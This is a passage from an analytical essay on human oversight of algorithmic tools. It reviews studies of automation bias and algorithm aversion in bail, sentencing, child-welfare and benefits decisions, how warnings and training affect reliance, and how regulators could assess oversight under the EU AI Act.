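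The participants were not public officials, and choosing someone to add up numbers is very different from hiring for a real job. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override. If officials think the same way, their agency's instructions on what to prioritise may matter more than their trust in its software.

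### When a score changes what counts

Green's case against human overseers draws partly on experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each person considered 25 real defendants, and a randomly chosen group of participants also saw a statistical risk score for each defendant. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew what had happened.

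Green and Chen measured the score's influence by dividing the change it made in people's average prediction by the change needed to match the score. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30% on average, the score is 50%, and people who see it say 42%. The average has moved 12 of a possible 20 points, an influence of 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

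This reliance was heavy but, on average, not excessive. Participants working alone wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7% of the defendants who caused none, compared with 14.8% for participants who saw the score and 10.1% for the score alone. Participants would generally have done better by relying more on the score. They could not tell how accurate it was, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to perform.

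However, the score influenced participants differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided prediction, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants. The score did not use race. Some of the difference arose because participants reacted to features such as previous convictions, which were more common among the black defendants and which the score had already counted. People can therefore introduce racial differences when they interpret a score that does not use race, even if they are not thinking about race.

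*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports a larger experiment that separated predicting risk from deciding what to do about it. Its 2,140 lay participants made simulated decisions about pretrial detention and government home-improvement loans. Both decisions involve more than risk, because a judge also has to consider a defendant's liberty and a loan officer may want to help low-income families.

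The score improved people's predictions in both settings, but it also changed how they weighed risk against other considerations. In the pretrial setting they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loans setting they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3% less aid. These changes can occur even when the score is accurate and the official understands it correctly. A loan officer, for example, could turn down a family she would have helped if she hadn't seen the score.

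These were members of the public making imaginary decisions, but there is some evidence that judges can be affected too. Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The experiment compared decisions made with and without the assessment, so it could not show whether the judges had changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave to it. Training could correct a mistaken estimate, but it would do little about a judge who had started to give risk more weight.

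### Release recommendations in Kentucky

Since 2011, Kentucky judges have had to consider a risk assessment when deciding whether to release someone before trial. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* explains that the law provided for releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail. Judges could override the recommendation but had to give a reason. If officials generally tended to defer to algorithms, this reform should have substantially reduced the state's jail population.

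*Disparate Interactions*, by Green and Chen, summarises Megan Stevenson's study of what happened. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. The share who got it rose only slightly, to about 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level, so at least 55% of defendants did not get the release that the tool recommended for them. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

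Kentucky's judges had reasons for caution unrelated to the tool's accuracy. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* blames the political pressure of winning and keeping a judgeship. An opponent may campaign on the case of a defendant whom the judge released and who then committed a violent crime, but nobody will find out if a defendant the judge jailed would have stayed out of trouble.

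Stevenson's figures cover the same state before and after a reform, so they are good evidence that judges' behaviour changed little. They are weaker evidence of under-reliance, because a judge may accept the tool's prediction but reject its recommendation. A recommendation to release someone combines an estimate of risk with a view about how much risk the public should bear. A judge can accept a forecast of a 20% chance of rearrest and still disagree with the legislature about whether that risk is low enough for release.

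Judges can disagree with a tool often and still be influenced by it. The economist Alex Albright later studied Kentucky bail decisions made between 2011 and 2013, using a change that altered the tool's recommendations but not its predictions. The recommendations influenced judges' decisions independently of the predictions. One possible reason is that an official recommendation to release partly shields a judge from blame if the defendant reoffends.

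*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that Albright also found that the gap in incarceration between black and white defendants grew after the reform, because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often and because judges overrode low- and moderate-risk ratings more often for black defendants. The Intercept quotes Stevenson's explanation that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for black defendants.

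Only the overrides look like selective adherence. The difference between counties could widen the statewide gap even if every judge treated black and white defendants alike. According to Green and Chen, Stevenson found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities, so the measured size of the problem depends partly on how researchers make the comparison. Two defendants with the same label can also differ in ways that a judge sees but that aren't in the data.

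Disagreement with release recommendations is common outside Kentucky too. *Judging Risk* cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from them as much as 66% of the time. This figure alone is weak evidence of the recommendations' influence, because nobody knows what the judges would have decided without them. Other officials may also have intervened. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in eight American jurisdictions and found that pretrial officers, like judges, can override the tool. A judge who appears to defer to an algorithm may be following a pretrial officer who has already overridden it.

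### Sentencing in Virginia and Maryland

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain nonviolent offences. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. Yet the scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending, partly because judges consistently departed from them by being lenient with young defendants. The tool tended to give young people high scores because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending.

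In showing this leniency, the judges were applying a principle that the score leaves out. Many people think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. It would be odd to call this leniency a failure of oversight, but a reviewer who only measured how well sentences tracked the risk of reoffending would record it as a mistake.

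De-Arteaga and colleagues describe another study, from Maryland, where people rather than an algorithm had made errors that produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly low, and tended to discount one that was mistakenly high. The study shows that the same judges can catch mistakes in one direction and miss them in the other. Defence lawyers also have good reason to point out a recommendation that is too harsh.

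### The randomised trial in Dane County

Other changes can always confound a comparison over time. Researchers avoided this by running a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The tool calculates the scores from the defendant's age and nine factors in their criminal record, and a formula turns them into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

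In this county, a judge at a first hearing either releases the defendant on a signature or requires a cash deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early paper on the trial, explains that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, so whether the judge saw the tool's output was essentially random. The judge could accept, modify or ignore it.

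*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions in the interim data with the tool's recommendations, which were calculated even for cases where the judge never saw them. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it and in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly four points.

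The trial shows that most of the 75.5% agreement would have occurred without the tool's recommendations, because the judge and the tool were responding to similar facts. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show how often the judge deferred to the tool. Where the two disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it.

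It is harder to find out whether the recommendation improved decisions. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved after release on a signature. Randomisation gets round this by making the groups with and without the recommendation comparable. Suppose that in each group, 70 of every 100 defendants would cause no trouble if released. If the judge releases 60 of those 70 without the recommendation and 63 with it, the recommendation has prevented three unnecessary bail orders. Researchers don't need to know the 70 to calculate this difference, because they can count the defendants who were released and caused no trouble in each group.

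Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions. They also found that always following the tool would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have committed no crime. The judge's frequent disagreement with the tool was therefore useful oversight, though a rule against under-reliance might have discouraged it.

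Taking part in a trial can affect how a judge decides. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to show that judges' biases can change the measured effect of a score. For example, a judge who sees hundreds of recommendations over 30 months may start to guess them in cases where none is shown. Her decisions with and without the tool would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the tool's influence. The Dane County results also may not hold elsewhere. Researchers have since run another randomised trial of the same tool in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial, which include all the information available to the judges when they decided.

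### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The Dane County trial compares decisions with and without advice, but the law mainly concerns what officials do when the advice is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to study this directly because of a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 estimating the risk to the children. For the highest-risk cases, the system displays an instruction to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's approval to refuse.

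The fault made some scores wrong, usually by a little but sometimes by a lot. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had seen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. If staff had followed the tool blindly, they would have treated cases with the same displayed score alike, whether or not the score was correct.

Staff did not defer to the displayed scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, but about 30% of the others. Their suspicion was also justified. Of the families investigated in that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

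The staff had not ignored the tool either. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among the cases that the corrected model rated as highest-risk. They appear to have used the score while checking it against other information. They could still open the county's records, where the data were correct, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether newer staff would do as well.

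They were less successful with scores that were too high. When such a score wrongly triggered an instruction to investigate, they did so in 57% of cases, compared with 66% of all cases with that instruction. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, so the 57% does not measure automation bias. The need for a supervisor's approval to override the instruction probably also contributed.

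The comparison also has a limit that matters for other systems, because the "true" score was the one the model would have produced with correct data. The study therefore shows that staff could catch faulty inputs, but not that they would notice if the model itself were mistaken about which children are at risk, since the records would contain no correct version for them to find.

### Why officials differ

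Part of the explanation is the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias comes from cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where people diagnose something that is already true. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what someone will do. A pilot can in principle check whether an engine is on fire, but nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will return to court, so people may feel freer to disagree with a forecast.

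If so, officials in a benefits office may defer to algorithms more than the evidence from bail hearings suggests. A fraud alert or a biometric match, like a warning light in a cockpit, is a claim about something that has already happened. The judges studied also have legal training, secure authority and a public role, and officials who process sixty files a day have much less of each.

Still, even less powerful officials do not seem to usually defer to algorithms. Thea Snow interviewed frontline public servants about how they used algorithmic tools. The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing* reports that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence here, because people who defer without noticing will describe themselves as independent. But the interviews agree with the court data and the hotline records,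 which do not depend on what officials believe about themselves.

Incentives explain some of the remaining differences. A Kentucky judge risked public blame for releasing someone, while a hotline worker needed permission to leave a high-scoring case alone. Both had a reason to choose the cautious option, which meant overriding the tool for the judge and following it for the hotline worker. Their choices therefore tell us little about how much they trusted the tools.

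### What a rule against over-reliance can miss

Selective adherence is easy to mistake for good oversight, because an official who practises it often disagrees with the system and may well be able to give reasons. Suppose the fraud-detection software wrongly flags 100 claimants from the local majority and 100 from an ethnic minority. In one office, officers reject half of the wrong flags in each group, so 50 people from each lose their benefits. In another, they reject 80 of the wrong flags against the majority and 40 against the minority, so 20 people from the majority and 60 from the minority lose their benefits.

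The second office follows 80 wrong flags, compared with 100 in the first, so it looks better under a rule aimed at over-reliance. But 60 of the 80 people it wrongly suspends belong to the minority. If the agency then urges its officers to question the software more, they may apply the extra scrutiny to flags against claimants they already find believable. Total errors would fall again, but the gap between the groups could grow.

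A lawyer could argue that the second office over-relies, in the sense of Article 14(4)(b), on flags against the minority. But the provider would have to look for that pattern, and the article's wording gives it little reason to. Laux and Ruschemeier prefer a clause for the harmonised standards that refers to research on human-AI interaction generally. That clause would cover selective adherence, as would the broader phrase "human-machine teaming issues" in the withdrawn American memorandum.

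Discrimination law already applies to the officers' decisions, whatever the AI Act requires. But each suspension may look defensible on its own, since the software did flag the claimant. A discriminatory pattern appears only when someone compares how often officers override flags on claimants from different groups, and an agency that has avoided collecting data on ethnicity may be unable to do this.

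## Do warnings and training change how far people rely on AI?

If officers keep following wrong flags, their agency will probably warn or train them, as the legal duties of awareness and training encourage. The officers may then know more about automation bias, reject the software's outputs more often, or get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but these changes do not have to occur together. An officer could pass a quiz on automation bias and still approve flags without reading them. She could also respond to a warning by rejecting far more flags, most of the additional ones without good reason. Decisions reliably improve only if she gets better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, which researchers have had the most trouble achieving.

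### Overriding more often and overriding better

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. The overseer overrides an output if the evidence that it is wrong crosses her threshold. Her results therefore depend on how well she can distinguish wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence she wants before she acts.

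Let H be the share of wrong outputs that she overrides and F the share of right outputs that she overrides. Her ability to tell them apart, called discrimination, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share to a standard normal score. A share of 50% becomes 0, for example, and a share of 84% becomes about 1. If she overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, d′ is zero, however many she overrides. The formula assumes that the strength of the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones.

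Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 recommendations to pay or suspend, and 100 of them are wrong. The officers override 40 of the 100 wrong ones (H = 0.40) and 45 of the 900 right ones (F = 0.05), so d′ is about 1.39. They let 60 of the software's errors through and add 45 of their own, so 105 decisions are wrong. The agency then issues a warning that makes officers more willing to override but no better at spotting mistakes. If F rises to 0.15 and d′ stays the same, H rises to about 0.64.

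| | H | F | d′ | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs overridden | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers follow every output | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Before the warning | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Warning that only increases overriding | 0.64 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 36 | 135 | 171 |
| Training that improves discrimination | 0.64 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 36 | 45 | 81 |

With the warning, officers catch 24 more wrong outputs but also reject 90 more correct ones. Training that raised their d′ to 2.00 could let them catch the same 24 without rejecting any more correct outputs. A manager who counted only the wrong outputs caught would see no difference between the warning and the training.

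These figures assume that overriding a wrong output corrects it. It does when the only choices are to pay or suspend, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. Overriding would then be worth less than the table shows.

The warning could still be worthwhile, because it prevents 24 missed errors while adding 90 needless overrides. The benefit outweighs the harm if a missed error does nearly four times as much harm as a needless override, which may well be true when the error is a wrong flag that cuts off a family's only income. But a needless override can also be disastrous. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected the identification.

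The trade-off also depends on how often the system is wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same warning would barely change the total number of errors, from about 215 to 213. If only ten were wrong, a missed error would have to do about 41 times as much harm as a needless override to justify the warning. A general warning is therefore more useful with an inaccurate system than with an accurate one, but people using accurate systems may need it more. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

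### Teaching students about automation bias

Skitka's report to NASA includes a second experiment that comes close to testing the awareness duty in Article 14. It put 144 students in the same flight simulation, with half of the crews working alone and half in pairs. All of them received the same warning as before that the aid could be wrong. Some crews were also told that they could check the aid's directives, and others that they must. A third group had to check every directive and was also taught that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what errors of omission and commission are, and how to prevent them.

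The aid gave six wrong directives. Crews who were told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of them, and crews who were told that they must check followed 3.31, a difference too small to be reliable. Crews who were taught about automation bias followed 2.59. This training raised H in the formula from 0.36 to 0.57.

Skitka's result is probably the best evidence for an awareness duty. The comparison group had already been warned that the aid could be wrong, so the improvement came from more than knowing that. The result also gives a court some reason to add a caution about over-reliance to the five cautions in *Loomis*. But the students also learned how to avoid the errors, and a single sentence in a presentence report might have much less effect.

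The experiment suggests that warning banners may not work. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid, but this made no difference to how many wrong directives they followed.

None of Skitka's interventions reduced errors of omission. The aid failed to announce six events, and crews missed 1.85 of them on average, regardless of their instructions. This is probably because a directive from the aid prompts people to check, whereas they can catch an unannounced event only by watching the gauges constantly. Similarly, a benefits officer who has learned about automation bias might read the file behind each flag but never look for underpayments that the software missed.

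*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), the published version, also reports that pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This is discouraging for the two-person rule on biometric matches, but that rule requires the second person to verify each match separately, and the second crew member in the study was doing multiplication problems instead of separately verifying each directive.

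Skitka did not report how often the students in this experiment rejected correct directives, so d′ is unknown. It probably rose, because anyone who looked at the gauges could see whether a directive was right and had no reason to reject a correct one. Most official decisions are much harder to check. The benefits officer can make a similar check when the file contains the employer's letter, but a judge cannot check a risk score this way, because no document in the file can show whether the defendant will reoffend. The students also did the task straight after the instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last a year in an office.

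### The Loomis cautions in an experiment

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin court's cautions. In the study, 878 Americans with jury experience considered bail in fifty past cases with the help of machine predictions. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

The cautions led participants to revise their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and changed their confidence in those estimates. But their bail decisions stayed the same, and they got no better at identifying the people who reoffended. This is what one would expect from Danielle Citron's objection to *Loomis*.

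To test whether the court's wording was the problem, Engel and Grgić-Hlača put the cautions in plainer language and also told participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were. The results were essentially the same. They also checked whether participants had ignored the cautions because they had already committed to a decision before seeing the prediction. Participants who saw the prediction from the start did not change their decisions either.

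Participants followed the machine less when the researchers used a more forceful version, which combined feedback, rewards for accuracy and strong graphical warnings. But their willingness to follow it fell particularly when its prediction was closer to the truth. This is a worse result than in the worked example, where the warning left discrimination unchanged.

The failure makes sense because the cautions apply equally to every score, so a reader can't use them to tell that a particular defendant's score of eight should be a four. Error rates, which critics found missing from the *Loomis* list, wouldn't show which individual scores are wrong either.

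Judges might do better than these participants because they hear from defence lawyers and must give independent reasons, but the experiment did not test this. It also concerned bail, whereas the court was writing about sentencing. It is still the most direct evidence on the cautions themselves, and it gives little reason to think they change decisions.

### A little knowledge of AI

AI literacy duties assume that people who understand AI will use it more sensibly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found a less straightforward pattern among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile. After most judgements, they received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

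Horowitz and Kahn also scored people's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

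If training works the same way, a one-hour introduction to AI could make a cautious officer more trusting. But the study did not randomly assign knowledge of AI, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many other ways. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is little data at the top of the scale. More importantly, participants could switch towards either right or wrong advice, so the curve shows how much they relied on AI, not whether they relied on it well.

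It is easy to increase people's knowledge of AI, or at least their confidence in that knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people did a role-playing exercise based on how a language model is trained. They rated their own AI literacy at 55.22 on average, compared with 51.44 for the 133 people in a control group. An employer could put such a result in its compliance file, but it doesn't measure whether those people had become better overseers, and Horowitz and Kahn's results are a reason to check.

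### Cadets at West Point

Training that combines AI with the job itself may do more. Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy, where all cadets study the responsible use of AI, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

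The cadets also responded to information about reliability, switching almost twice as often when the adviser had been tested extensively as when it was still in training, whereas the young people in the public sample made almost no distinction. A good overseer should take reliability into account as the cadets did, and the result is encouraging for the nearly 60 countries that have endorsed a declaration calling for military personnel to be trained against automation bias.

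It is harder to tell whether the cadets were also better at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected it at about the same rate, 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. But the study counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The rejection rates therefore seem to include many people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already correct, so they probably overstate aversion and could hide a difference between the groups.

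The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of training. The army selects its cadets, and this group was 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample. The cadets also scored higher in practice rounds, 77% against 52%, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The gap in following wrong advice remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex and background in AI, but they accept that they cannot prove training caused it.

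### Trained doctors and faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial is sometimes taken to show that training fails. The doctors diagnosed six fictional patients with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers offered half of them ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

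The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. The advice was wrong in only half of their cases, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Twenty hours of training, much more than most employers will provide, clearly did not make these doctors immune to faulty advice.

But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results cannot show what effect it had. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. Doctors who recognised and ignored the faulty advice would still have been at a disadvantage against colleagues who received good advice, so some of the gap reflects the lack of good advice rather than automation bias.

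Medical experience seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

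The two groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were good, so an employer would have struggled to tell them apart until the AI made a mistake. The experienced radiologists could see more in the image that contradicted the suggestion, much as the students could read the gauges. This suggests that agencies should spend at least as much training time on the work itself, such as teaching benefits officers to read payroll records, as on AI. But even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

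### Chatbots, persuasion and richer screens

Some of the strongest evidence that a brief warning can change people's behaviour comes from research on persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning on 3,208 Americans who talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced belief change by 48% without significantly reducing trust in generative AI generally.

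This effect is much larger than that of the *Loomis* cautions. The warning may have worked better because it described a specific tactic that people could watch for in the conversation. Political views also can't be scored as right or wrong, so halving the change in belief could mean that people resisted manipulation, or that they also ignored some accurate information. An overseer has to recognize when to accept the system's outputs as well as when to resist them, because they are usually right.

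An experiment with a clearer measure of success produced a weaker result. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by importance in survival scenarios with help from an AI assistant. An AI literacy lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. Part of the difficulty was that the assistant responded to users' input, and its advice tended to be worse when it repeated more of their mistakes.

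Training people to doubt AI does not help much if the AI agrees with a user because it has copied her error. This problem matters for designs that ask an officer to record a provisional view before she sees the system's output. Recording it first keeps her view independent of the system's, but if the system is a chatbot that can read her view, its agreement is no longer an independent check.

Changing the interface may not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. With one interface, they overrode 43.8% of wrong advice and 32.2% of correct advice. With another, they overrode 35.4% of wrong advice and 22.6% of correct advice. Their ability to tell the two apart,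 measured by d′, was very low with both interfaces (about 0.31 and 0.38). The interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not detectably improve their ability to tell when it was wrong.

Here, participants made fewer mistakes when they overrode the AI less often. If every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, they would have been wrong in about 38% of trials with the first interface and 33% with the second. They would have been wrong in 25% if they had always followed the AI. A provider worried only about over-reliance would have chosen the first interface.

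The results on screens come from one experiment and do not rule out better designs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, points out that overseers must first notice the relevant evidence, which a poor interface or too little time can prevent. Showing the employer's letter beside the flag could therefore raise d′ in a way that another chart of the software's confidence would not. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) considers training and confidence scores as ways to improve oversight, and notes that their benefits appear inconsistent.

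### How close the experiments come to a legal mandate

Of these experiments, only Engel and Grgić-Hlača's tested warnings that a court had ordered. Skitka's lesson on automation bias resembles what a provider might offer under Article 14(4)(b), but she gave it to students more than twenty years before the AI Act. The doctors' course resembles the training an employer might provide for its overseers. The research on cadets and on the nine countries compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it did not test an intervention.

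Training required by law would also take place under different conditions from the experiment. The students in Skitka's study heard a researcher explain the errors in person, just before a short task. An employer that has to train 3,000 people might buy a video instead, and its staff will see the same warning hundreds of times. But an employer can also repeat the training, use mistakes from its own files as examples, and reduce caseloads so that officers have time to apply what they learned.

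None of these studies compares how far people relied on a system before and after such a duty came into force. Laux and Ruschemeier think further empirical research will be essential for effective safeguards, and the delay to Article 14 gives researchers some time to prepare it. They could compare benefits agencies that buy new software, and so come under the awareness duty early, with agencies that keep their existing systems. The comparison would be informative only if they measured both groups beforehand, because agencies that replace their software may differ from those that don't, and the new software may make different mistakes. They would also need to record both F and H, since officers who follow fewer wrong flags may have become better at spotting them or may be rejecting more flags of every kind.

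## Can a regulator tell whether oversight works?

In experiments, researchers decide in advance which outputs will be wrong, so they can count how many errors the participants catch. A regulator inspecting a benefits office doesn't know in advance which outputs were wrong. It finds thousands of past decisions, some of them mistaken, and officers who say they read every file. From this it has to work out whether the officers relied too much on the software, and whether the agency or the software company broke the law by letting them.

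### Proving what an overseer was aware of

Laux and Ruschemeier expect the awareness duty in Article 14 to be hard to enforce, partly because awareness is an inner state. That alone doesn't make enforcement hopeless, since courts already infer intent from conduct. A burglar's crowbar, for example, is good evidence of what he intended. But when an officer approves a wrong flag, her approval doesn't show whether she had forgotten about automation bias, remembered it but had no time to act on it, or read the file and made an honest mistake.

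One way around this is to treat automation bias itself as evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier reason that if providers must make overseers effectively aware of the bias, its occurrence could show that the providers failed. This inference is rather weak, because awareness does not reliably prevent bias. Participants in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment understood the *Loomis* cautions well enough to revise their estimates of risk, but still made the same bail decisions.

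The authority would also have to prove the bias, and a single decision will rarely be enough. Suppose a system flags a mismatch in a claimant's file, and an officer suspends the payments even though an employer's letter in the file explains the mismatch. The officer may have misread the letter. If the officer suspended payments in 40 such cases, each with a document that contradicted the flag, misreading would be a poor explanation. But legal proceedings often start from one failure, and a claimant normally has only their own file.

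Psychologists would use an experiment to settle the matter, such as having officers decide old cases again with and without the software. Laux and Ruschemeier think such re-enactments would probably cost too much and take too long. The software and the caseload may also have changed by the time of the proceedings.

No standardised test for automation bias is available, though one would be cheaper. The nearest model is the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to look for unconscious prejudice. They still disagree about how well it predicts behaviour, and it does not measure lapses in attention. Even a good test would measure only an officer's general tendency to defer, so it could not show that she deferred in the claimant's case.

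### When the right answer is disputed

To show that an overseer wrongly followed an output, one must first show that the output was wrong. The employer's letter makes this easy, but many cases have no such evidence.

Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the problem with the hiring tool whose provider set an 80% threshold for fairness. It selects women at a rate of 0.30 and men at 0.40, a ratio of 75%, which fails the provider's own test. The overseer sees these figures, looks at the applications, decides the selection is fair and approves it.

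She let through an output that was faulty by the provider's standard but not by her own. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's threshold does not bind her and that she should apply EU non-discrimination law instead, because Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights. That law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics, and it sets no figure she can check the result against. An authority that accused her employer of poor oversight could spend most of the case arguing about whether the shortlist was discriminatory.

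Overriding the tool would not have shown whether her oversight worked either. If she had added one more woman to the interviews, some people would have called it a correction and others under-reliance on the tool.

Oversight is hardest to evaluate in the courts. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the outcome of a legal procedure can only be assessed through another legal procedure, since no outside measure of a correct judgment exists. A researcher can show that seeing a risk score changed judges' sentences, but cannot determine from the data whether the new sentences were worse.

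### What an agreement rate shows

Because of these difficulties, an authority may turn to the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the overseer's decision matches the system's output. The rate is easy to calculate and does not require the authority to judge anyone's state of mind. A very high rate also looks like proof of rubber-stamping.

Suppose officers review 1,000 files in which the software recommends either paying or suspending. The software is wrong in 100 of the files, and the officers override it in 50 of the 1,000. Their agreement rate is 95%, but the number of wrong final decisions depends on which 50 files they overrode.

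| Overrides that hit a wrong output | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs overturned | Final errors | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 95% |
| 25 of 50 | 75 | 25 | 100 | 95% |
| 5 of 50 | 95 | 45 | 140 | 95% |
| No overseer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

In general, if the software makes W wrong recommendations and the officers make V overrides, of which c are justified, then

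final errors = (W − c) + (V − c) = W + V − 2c

The officers therefore reduce the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are justified. In the third row, only one override in ten is right. Officers picking 50 files at random would be expected to do as well, because the software is wrong in one file in ten. The officers in this row leave 40 more errors than the software would have made alone, but their agreement rate is the same as that of officers who halved its errors.

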